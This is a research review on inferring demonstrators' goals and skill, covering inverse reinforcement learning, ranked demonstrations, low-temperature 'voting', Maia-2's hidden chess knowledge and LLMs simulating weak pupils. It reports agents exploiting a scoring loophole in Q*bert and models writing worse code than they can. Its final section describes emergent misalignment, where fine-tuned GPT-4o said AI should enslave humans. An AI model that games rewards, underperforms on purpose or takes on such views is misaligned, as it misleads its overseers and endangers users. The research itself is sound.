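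The researchers tried this on three tasks and measured how often each model predicted correctly. The models predicted the next move in the mazes and in chess, and which colour a speaker was describing in a game about colours.

| Task | Inferred budgets | Inferred noise or search setting | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through a maze | 44% | 20% | 16% (fixed search of 20 steps) |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% (literal meaning only) |
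| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% (literal meaning only) |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% | 42.06% (imitation without search) |

The maze result is the most impressive, but the test was easy because Jacob and colleagues simulated the walkers with the same planner that their method assumes. The five walkers had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, and they attribute its remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, so competence was easier to recover than intent even under ideal conditions.

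The colour data came from 46,994 rounds of a game between people, in which a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of times the players reasoned about each other. For example, a speaker thinking about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more typical purple. Inferring budgets made no real difference to accuracy, but the inferred budgets were plausible, since the weakest pairs seemed to use words literally and stronger pairs sometimes reasoned further.

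In chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win and inferred only how far ahead each group of players searched. The inferred search grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. This is good evidence that it measures some aspect of competence, but it doesn't test whether the method can infer a goal. If someone lost on purpose, the model would have to represent them as a player who had barely searched.

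Physical ability raises a similar problem. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, studied a robot that helps a person to shop when only the person knows the shopping list and neither of them can pick up every item. If the robot disregards what the person can do, it may conclude that they don't want an item that they merely can't lift. Lee and colleagues split the effect of each action into two parts:

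P(next state | state, action) = Σ P(next state | state, outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over two outcomes, success and failure. The first factor describes the physical world, and the second describes the person's ability, which the robot estimates by counting successes and failures. In simulation, this approach outperformed a planner with no model of ability, and also earned more reward in a trial with 28 people.

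The robot can do this because it sees the attempt as well as the outcome, whereas finished text and code usually show only the outcome. The experiment also allowed people to fail deliberately to signal that they couldn't do something. This is harmless between partners, but it shows how easily a person can stage a failure.

### Several demonstrators of different quality

Comparing demonstrators who share a goal adds information, particularly if the observer knows roughly how good they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one demonstrator is perfect and that each of the others falls short by at most a known amount ξ. An example would be a racing team with professionals, test drivers and beginners.

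Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the professional always takes route A and the test driver always takes route B. The professional's choice implies that A is at least as good as B, or R(A) ≥ R(B), which rules out half of all pairs of rewards. If the test driver is known to lose at most 0.2, then A is better by at most that much, or R(A) − R(B) ≤ 0.2, which leaves 18% of all pairs.

Poiani and colleagues derive a general limit on how bad an action can be if the perfect demonstrator never takes it and demonstrator i sometimes does:

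loss from taking a in s ≤ ξᵢ / (dᵢ(s) × πᵢ(a|s))

Here dᵢ(s) measures how often demonstrator i passes through state s, with later visits counting for less, and πᵢ(a|s) is how often they take action a there. An action that a nearly perfect demonstrator takes often can't be much of a mistake. With a discount rate of 0.9, a single action could in principle lower the return by up to 10, but if a demonstrator with ξ = 0.5 always takes that action, it can lower the return by at most 0.5.

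Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the full set of possible rewards never takes less data with additional, imperfect demonstrators than with the perfect one alone, and can take much more. Let p be the lowest probability with which the imperfect demonstrators take the actions they use. In the hardest cases, when ξ is smaller than p, part of the required sample grows in proportion to ξ²/p³, so halving p multiplies that part by eight. This is because the limits depend on how often the demonstrators take each action, and rare actions take many samples to measure.

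The limits add nothing if ξ is very large or if everyone behaves like the expert. Like the limits that Kim and colleagues use, ξ has to come from outside the demonstrations, and a value that is too small can exclude the true reward. The work is also purely theoretical.

IRLEED, the method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, tries to learn the quality of each demonstrator from the data. Unlike the earlier ILEED, which estimates expertise without inferring a reward, IRLEED fits a shared reward R together with each demonstrator's error about that reward (εᵢ) and their rationality (βᵢ). Each demonstrator's behaviour influences R in proportion to βᵢ, so more consistent people have more influence.

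The drawback is that many combinations fit equally well. In the two-route example, let d be how much better route A really is than route B, and let ε be the error in a driver's perception of that difference. All of the following produce Ann's 73% and Ben's 95%:

| True advantage of A, d | Ann's ε | Ben's ε | Ann's β | Ben's β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
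| −1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, route B is better and both drivers are wrong about it. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the solution isn't unique and that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward. They penalise large values of ε, which favours the first row. This amounts to assuming that people's ideas of the task are nearly right and that their errors aren't all in the same direction. If Ann and Ben learned their routes from the same outdated map, the method would treat their shared mistake as part of the goal.

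IRLEED did well in tests where the demonstrators fitted its assumptions. In a simulated grid, it improved on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning by an average of 30.3% across 121 combinations of demonstrator accuracy and consistency. The gain was largest when demonstrators consistently pursued a mistaken version of the reward. In a simulated moon landing with inconsistent and inaccurate demonstrators, its reward was 1.28 times that of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for a standard method called IQ.

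Tests with human data were less informative about intent. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled people playing two Atari video games with recordings of an expert program. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 910 in *Space Invaders* and 9,336 in *Q\*bert*, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ. But the human recordings also had different colours and frame rates, so part of the gain may have come from handling those differences. The researchers checked the inferred rewards only in the grid.

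In *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues assume that demonstrator i behaves optimally in a fraction αᵢ of cases and badly in the rest, with α differing between people. They train a classifier to predict who took each action, then convert its predictions into a score for how likely the action is to be optimal. The labels are ambiguous, however, because swapping "optimal" and "bad" and replacing every α with 1 − α fits the data just as well. The researchers therefore ask an expert about at least one action to settle which label is which.

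With that help, the method worked in simulated control tasks even when every demonstrator behaved optimally only 5–15% of the time. It performed about as well as methods trained on the optimal actions alone. It assumes that everyone's bad behaviour comes from the same distribution, so it would be less reliable with demonstrators who fail in different ways.

### Ranked demonstrations

If demonstrations are ranked, the observer knows which ones served the goal better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, which trains a neural network to give higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations. The loss is the same as for the reward models used in RLHF, except that the sum of the predicted rewards over a demonstration replaces the score for an answer.

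Suppose three clumsy robots walk 10, 20 and 30 metres, and someone ranks them in that order. A reward that increases with distance fits the ranking and gives a walk of 100 metres a higher score than any of the three. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would instead fit a policy that walks about 20 metres, the average. The ranking also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, which would fit the unranked demonstrations.

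For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 games played by a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. They trained a reward network on thousands of pairs of excerpts from these games, with the score and number of lives hidden, and then trained a new player to maximise the predicted reward.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which doesn't need a person to rank the demonstrations. D-REX clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting behaviour by how much noise was added, on the assumption that more noise makes it worse. The two methods used different demonstrations, so each should be compared with its own.

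| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

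These are averages from the best of three training runs. T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, counting two in which a simulated robot had to run forward.

A high score doesn't always mean the method found the goal. In *Q\*bert*, the reward that T-REX learned tracked the real score poorly, but the player trained on it found a repeatable way to score that was absent from the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge. D-REX's player exploited a known loophole in the same game that gives almost unlimited points. In *Pong*, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear winner, which was still enough to beat its very weak demonstrations.

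T-REX tolerates some mistakes in the ranking. On one simulated robot, it still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare Atari recordings, the workers' rankings agreed with the true scores on 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. With recordings of human beginners ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best beginner in three games but not in two others. It could also learn from a program's attempts ranked in the order they were produced, assuming that later ones were better.

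In all these cases, the ranking adds information about the goal that the demonstrations lack. If the rankers have a different goal from the demonstrators, T-REX will learn the rankers' goal. This is useful to a developer who trusts the rankers, but it doesn't reveal what the demonstrators intended.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible performance has to exceed

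(error from imperfect optimisation) + 2e/(1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the second term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short by more than 2. Improvement is therefore easiest to guarantee over poor demonstrators, and a small error in the reward can use up the whole margin over a good one.

Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks, because no one ranks above anyone else. They also constructed datasets on which a method that uses known limits on the demonstrators' suboptimality recovers the goal almost exactly, while the maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount. These examples were built to make a point, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

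D-REX depends on the demonstrator being better than chance at their own goal. The coder from the earlier example writes a security hole 88% of the time. If half of the clone's actions are random, it writes the hole 69% of the time. D-REX ranks the noisier code lower, so it learns a reward for writing holes. That reward is correct if the coder is a saboteur, but if the coder is honest and learned the check from a faulty tutorial, the noise made the code safer and the reward favors the opposite of what the coder wanted.

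## Does an imitator inherit its demonstrators' skill level?

T-REX and similar methods outperform their demonstrators by inferring a goal and pursuing it. Behaviour cloning doesn't infer a goal. A cloned model that samples answers at the frequencies it learned makes its demonstrators' mistakes as often as they do, but a small change to the sampling can make it better than any of them.

### Copying as a vote

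Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what an imitator can achieve with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. Each input x goes to one of k demonstrators, picked at random, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that demonstrator i answers y. The best-fitting model averages these probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

The model's expected reward is then the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best of them. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, a model that copies all three finds it 40% of the time.

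Most language models have a temperature setting, τ, which changes the probabilities after training. The usual form raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is the one demonstrators gave most often. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare low temperature to a majority vote, although the winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half.

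Suppose each demonstrator finds the best move in a chess position 40% of the time and makes each of four different errors 15% of the time. In another position, they also find the best move 40% of the time, but they all make the same tempting blunder the other 60%.

| Temperature | Best move, with four different errors | Best move, with one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
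| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The demonstrators are equally good in both columns. Lowering the temperature removes their mistakes if they each make different ones, but if they tend to make the same mistake, it removes the best move instead.

Shared aims survive in the same way as shared mistakes, because the vote depends only on what people did. At very low temperature, a model will always write the line that fills the list of message numbers if three in ten programmers leave it out, and never if seven in ten do, whether those seven forgot, learned from a bad tutorial or wanted a way in. A few saboteurs will usually lose the vote, but every context has its own vote, so they can win in situations that hardly anyone else has written about.

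Under the Boltzmann rule, lowering the temperature τ has the same effect as raising β, because raising the probabilities to the power 1/τ turns exp(βR) into exp((β/τ)R). The coder who writes a security hole 88% of the time has βd = 2. At a temperature of 0.25 this becomes 8, and the imitator writes the hole 99.97% of the time. The imitator is then a more reliable saboteur than the coder if the coder was a saboteur, and a worse programmer if the coder was honest but mistaken.

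Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms every demonstrator if and only if it would do so by always taking its top choice. They describe two cases where the model is certain to outperform them. In one, a single expert plays perfectly except when they pick a move at random. In the other, each of several experts is perfect in their own area and guesses everywhere else. Both cases assume that mistakes are random, much as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does.

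### Chess models that outplay their data

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a chess site that rates each player's strength. They trained several models with 50 million parameters, each on games between players below a certain rating. The training text contained each game's moves and result, but no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strengths, and the researchers used the results to estimate the model's rating.

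At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. At higher temperatures, none of the three models outperformed its demonstrators.

The gain came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the rise was more than five percentage points. This fits the familiar picture of a weak player who does reasonably well until they make a serious mistake. The vote removes such mistakes if different players make them at different moments.

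Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because its demonstrators were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes extra mistakes, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of games, the stronger groups did vary less in their choice of move. But mid-game positions rarely repeat, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endings, and the explanation is based on only three models.

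If the explanation is right, voting mainly corrects errors of execution. It can't supply an idea that few of the players had. Most vulnerabilities in the secure-programming contest came from missing or mistaken ideas about security. Voting would remove these vulnerabilities too if every team had a different misconception, but it would keep any vulnerability that came from a misconception most teams shared.

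These models write each move one character at a time, so the vote is over characters, not moves. Suppose the best move in the table is a queen move, which starts with Q, and the four errors are all knight moves, which start with N. At very low temperature the model writes N, because the knight moves together have 60% of the votes, and then plays one of the errors. Language models also write their answers one token at a time, so choosing the most probable next token doesn't always lead to the most common answer.

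### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its demonstrators. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever demonstrators know a subject. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge that no single demonstrator has.

To compare them, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people, places and organisations, so that no model could already know about it. They then trained language models on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones.

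In the denoising test, each expert got a random 20% of the facts right. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed near 20% at temperature 1. One correct expert in five was enough because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while only a few agreed on any particular false one.

Voting fails when a misconception is popular, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real misconceptions often are. Skill selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 30% of the time about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. Both would score 60% on a test split evenly between the two fields. If each wrote nine-tenths of the text in their own field, a model that copies them would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% in both fields.

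This works even at temperature 1. It doesn't contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, which assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each input. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model sampled at temperature 1 can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. The condition requires that the better expert tends to be the one who writes more. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

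Selecting the most knowledgeable demonstrators can cause a problem when demonstrators have different aims. The people who know and write the most about a product often work for the company that sells it. A model that learns from them picks up their reasons for writing along with their knowledge. Abreu and colleagues did not test this kind of case, since all their experts wrote what they believed.

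Generalisation was harder. The questions needed two facts that no single expert knew together, such as which country a person was born in and what that country's capital is. The model answered 34% of them correctly, against 20% for simple guessing strategies based on which names tend to occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right. Each step was then a fact that some expert knew, so the problem was again largely one of selection.

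### Playing down to the company

The theory so far concerns how good an imitator can get. A separate question is why a model performs badly. It may lack the knowledge to do better, or it may have learned to predict people who lack that knowledge.

Codex, which OpenAI built in 2021 by training a language model on public code, was an early example of a model that wrote worse code than it could. When the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that ran one step too far, its completions failed more often than after clean code. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider in larger models. This is unsurprising because the training loss rewards accurate prediction of the code that comes next. Careless code is usually followed by more careless code, and a larger model is better at detecting which kind it is continuing. Unfamiliarity with the bugs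 probably doesn't explain the gap, since bugs of this kind are very common in public code.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides more direct evidence that a model estimates its demonstrators' skill. Karvonen trained a model with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, without giving it player ratings. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activations. Using activations from partway through a game, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so some of the signal was present without training.

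Karvonen next averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a "skill vector" v, which he added to the model's activations x during play:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α makes the model play worse. The model played Stockfish at its lowest level, which he rates at about 1300.

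| Starting position | Win rate, unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the vector made little difference in normal games, so it doesn't give the model much new ability. In games that began with 20 random moves, it multiplied the win rate by 2.6. Random moves resemble very weak play, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model probably inferred that both players were bad and continued the game as they would, until the vector changed that estimate. The vector recovered only part of the lost ability, though, and positions after random moves may also be harder to play because the training games contain few like them.

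The evidence for code is more mixed. The small models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested wrote bugs more often than fixes, but the lowest token probability in a line was usually higher for the fix, regardless of which versions were in the training data. For StarCoder2-7B, it was higher for the fix in 76% of pairs when the model had seen neither version and in 73% when it had seen both. It was higher for the fix less often when the model had seen only the fix (68%) than when it had seen only the bug (78%), which is hard to explain if the measure reflects only correctness. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer line has more chances to contain an improbable token, and the fix was the longer line in 59% of the fix-only pairs but 48% of the bug-only pairs.

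The type of bug also mattered. When the bug was a wrong operator, such as a plus for a minus, the models favoured the fix regardless of which version was in their training data. When it was a wrong number, they favoured the version they had been trained on. When the training data of Mellum-4B, another small open model, contained only the fix, its average token probability was higher for the right number in 87 pairs and for the wrong one in 31. When the data contained only the bug, it was higher for the right number in 56 pairs and for the wrong one in 102. The surrounding code often determines which operator is right, but a number can be an arbitrary constant that a model can learn only from its training data, and in those cases the bad imitation probably does reflect missing knowledge.

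### One model at eleven skill settings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of the question so far. It studies Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves from the position and both players' ratings. Maia-2 has eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Its developers trained it on games labelled with these settings, so changing the setting changes which players it imitates without changing its weights.

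Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They then compared two explanations, that the low settings remove chess knowledge from the network's internal state, or that the knowledge stays there but has less influence on the move.

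They defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat or the king is exposed. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-skill move dealt with at least one concept that the low-skill move did not. They trained linear probes to detect each concept from Maia-2's activations, separately for each rating setting. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. When Maia-2's move at the lowest setting fails to address a threat, a probe can still detect the threat from its activations.

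A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to recover the good moves from the network. They froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough examples, they retrained a copy of this layer to give the best move at every rating setting. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and strengthened internal features associated with the relevant concept.

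| Rating setting | Best move, unchanged | Features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

These figures are for positions that the retraining had not used. Strengthening random features instead raised the lowest band only to 16.3%.

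Jiao and colleagues also retrained the layer only on activations from the highest setting, to check whether the results in the last column arose because retraining taught the layer to play well from low-skill activations that had held nothing useful. The layer still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band. This was almost as good as a layer trained on low-skill activations, so the two kinds of activation must hold much the same information in much the same form.

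Maia-2's blunders at the lowest setting are in a sense successes, because its task is to predict weak players, who blunder in those positions. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell this imitation from ignorance. But an observer can also examine the network's internals, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggested doing with the poker player's brain. That helped here because the researchers had defined the concepts independently.

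One limitation of the result is the choice of positions. Jiao and colleagues kept only those where Maia-2 finds the best move at high settings. This excluded positions that it misplays at every level, where it is more likely to lack the necessary knowledge. The selection also guarantees a blunder at the lowest setting, so the 14.4% figure doesn't measure how well Maia-2 normally plays when imitating a weak player.

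The separate output layers are a more serious limitation. In every band but the lowest, a layer retrained for one concept did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. To use the 71 layers in a game, someone would have to know which concept mattered in each position, and that knowledge is a large part of being good at chess. The experiment shows that information about the board is still present at low settings, but not that the weak player contains a strong one.

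All 172 concepts describe the current position, so planning several moves ahead remains untested. Jiao and colleagues caution that their results don't show that language models work in the same way, or that a model with weak output is deliberately hiding its abilities. Maia-2 also learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and a network trained only on beginners' games probably wouldn't have the same unused knowledge.

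### Language models that can't act unskilled

A rating setting can make Maia-2 play like a beginner, but instructing a language model to perform like one usually doesn't work. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader and warned them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5% of the answers right, while real pupils in grades four to six got 68.7%.

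Real pupils' scores varied widely, while the models' scores all clustered near the top, a difference the average does not show. On a scale where 0 means two groups have the same spread of scores, two halves of the real pupils differed by 0.006, and the models differed from the pupils by 0.63 to 0.77. Random guessing differed from the pupils by 0.52, so it matched their spread more closely than any of the models did. The newer and larger models tended to differ more.

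Prompting models to answer as a below-average pupil worked unreliably, and the prompt had little effect on one of the two models given it. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones made the average score match, but the altered answers had almost no relation to which questions pupils found hard.

Limiting the information available to the model worked better. Balog and Bakken had each model note down at most four facts from the text, then removed the text and had it answer from the notes. The gap between the models and real pupils fell from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. Dropping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model pick the most important ones, so the improvement seems to come from the limit itself. Even then, the questions that were hard for the models were a poor match for those that were hard for pupils. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.22 to 0.38,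 compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because questions that are hard to guess are also hard for children.

A related failure appears in longer conversations. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined conversations in which trainee and working teachers practised on simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what they knew, what they misunderstood and how they reasoned. The researchers call it "competence leakage" when the model goes beyond the profile, for instance when a third-grader who is supposed to struggle with borrowing in subtraction does it correctly. Leaked knowledge accounted for 37%, 67% and 55% of the departures from the profile in the three lessons. They chose the 130 conversations because each contained at least one departure, so the figures don't measure how common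 departures are.

Xu and colleagues then replayed the teachers' remarks that had set off the leaks. Given only the subtraction question, GPT-5.3-chat went beyond the profile 62% of the time. With the earlier conversation included, it did so 70–90% of the time, depending on how they presented the conversation. A test with single questions would therefore have understated how often the simulated pupil went beyond its profile.

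More capable models leaked less in these replays, but in the reading test they were often less like children. The difference in instructions may explain this. A profile lists the pupil's misunderstandings, so keeping to it mostly means following detailed instructions, which stronger models do better. A model told to "act like a fifth-grader" has to work out which questions a child would get wrong. More reasoning didn't help with the profiles either. With the conversation included, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more when set to reason at length.

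### Prompting for weakness and training on it

Maia-2 plays like a beginner on request because training tied each rating setting to games by players with that rating. Most language models have had no similar training tying "fifth-grader" to answers by fifth-graders. The phrase indicates roughly how old the pupil is, but not which answers that pupil would give. Balog and Bakken also point out that developers optimise these models to be helpful assistants, which pushes them towards correct answers whatever role they are playing.

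Training on the mistakes themselves supplies the missing information. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with prompting. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on records from many learners in a subject, then trained a separate copy on each learner's records. The larger models they tested instead received a description of each learner and their past work in the prompt.

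| Task | Trained on the learner's records | GPT-5.4, prompted | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: predicts the player's actual move | 51.5% | 23.2% | 45.4% |
| Maths: predicts the option the student chose | 63.8% | 61.2% | not tested |

In chess, the small trained models matched the players' moves more than twice as often as the far larger prompted model. In one position, three players made three different moves, and the trained models predicted all three. Maia-2 predicted the same move for every player because it distinguishes players only by rating, and GPT-5.4 predicted none of the three correctly. The advantage in maths was small. Each question has four options and students answer many questions correctly, so a model that mostly picks the correct answer will often match the student anyway.

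Training a model on weak players' data reproduces weak play more faithfully than asking a model to play weakly. Whether the training also removes knowledge depends on what else the model learned, before or at the same time. A model that has seen only players rated up to 1000 has no other source of chess knowledge, and can improve on them only by voting, selection or generalisation. If it has also seen strong players, with labels to tell them apart, it can keep what it learned from them, as Maia-2 apparently does. The effect of fine-tuning a capable model on bad answers is harder to predict. The loss rewards only the bad answers, so the model can lower it either by losing the relevant knowledge or by learning when not to use it. This fine-tuning may also change more than the model's skill.

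*StudentSim* offers an ambiguous hint about the last case. After the trained chess models had imitated a player's mistake, Yang and colleagues gave them a tutor's advice, and the models then found the engine's preferred move 91% of the time. A model that had lost the ability to find good moves would probably not recover so easily. But the researchers had also trained the models on examples of advice followed by the right move, and some of the advice explained the correction outright. The models may therefore have learned to follow advice rather than draw on knowledge they already had. The score also measures only whether a model finds the right move, not whether the real player would have found it with the same help.

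## Do models pick up the aims behind demonstrations?

An imitator can learn how well its demonstrators perform without learning what they were trying to do. To test whether it has learned their aims, researchers need situations where copying the demonstrated actions and pursuing the demonstrated goal lead to different results. They can create these for robots by changing the objects on the table, and for language models by training on examples that imply a certain motive and then asking about something unrelated.

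### Robots that need a new method

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot can watch a video of a person doing a task and then do the task in its own scene. The robot's scene differs from the video at one of four levels, and the robot isn't told which. In one example, the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag.

| Level | What the robot has | What it can still copy |
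|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same tea bag in the same place | The motion |
| L1 | The same tea bag in a different place | The final position of each object |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves | The task of making tea |
| L3 | No tea, only matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose, a drink |

The researchers recorded more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot demonstrations covering over 50 tasks. They ran four models on physical robots. Each model first trained on 15, 30 or 45 tasks and then received ten robot demonstrations of each new task. Volunteers watched the results and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

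| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models struggle to imitate intent mainly when they must reach the same goal with an object that works differently. XSkill, the best model at the first three levels, loses almost half its successes at L3, although ACT's performance hardly changes.

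Failure at L3 doesn't necessarily mean the robot missed the goal. π0.5 takes its instructions as text, so the researchers gave it a written description of each video, including the underlying intent. Its success rate still fell from 37% to 28%. A new object also differs in weight and shape and needs a different grip. In some L3 failures, the robot grasped the object with a plausible motion but then put it in the wrong place or let go too early, which may have been a clumsy attempt at the right goal.

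Success at L3 is ambiguous too. The training data included robot demonstrations at every level, so a robot could learn to handle the matcha powder without working out what it was for. New tasks, for which the training data had no robot demonstrations, test inference more directly, and the drop disappears on them. With the largest training set, the physical robots succeeded on 23% of new-task trials at L0 and 25% at L3. In simulation, no model exceeded 13% on new tasks. On familiar simulated tasks, success was 62% at L0 and 63% at L3. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated substitutes, which the robot could often handle in much the same way as the originals. The collapse at L3 therefore applies only to physical robots doing tasks they were trained on.

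The robots clearly used the videos to identify the task. When the researchers showed the simulated Diffusion Policy robot a video of an unrelated task, its success rate fell from 67% to zero. ACT's fell from 81% to 30%, and it probably still succeeded sometimes because the objects in front of a robot often reveal the task. It is much less clear whether the robots learned anything about the task's purpose.

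### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

Language models provide stronger evidence, because researchers can question a fine-tuned model about topics its training examples didn't cover. A team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no comment or explanation, in experiments first released in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the results in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

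The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Unexpectedly, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who had only said they were bored. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and discard incoherent ones.

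| Training data | Request | Answer | Misaligned answers to the open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | – | – | 0% |
| Insecure code | Ordinary coding request | Code with a hole | 20% |
| Secure code | The same ordinary requests | Code without a hole | No similar effect |
| Educational | Asks for insecure code, for example for a class | The same code with a hole | No similar effect |

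The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model, and was close to zero in weaker ones.

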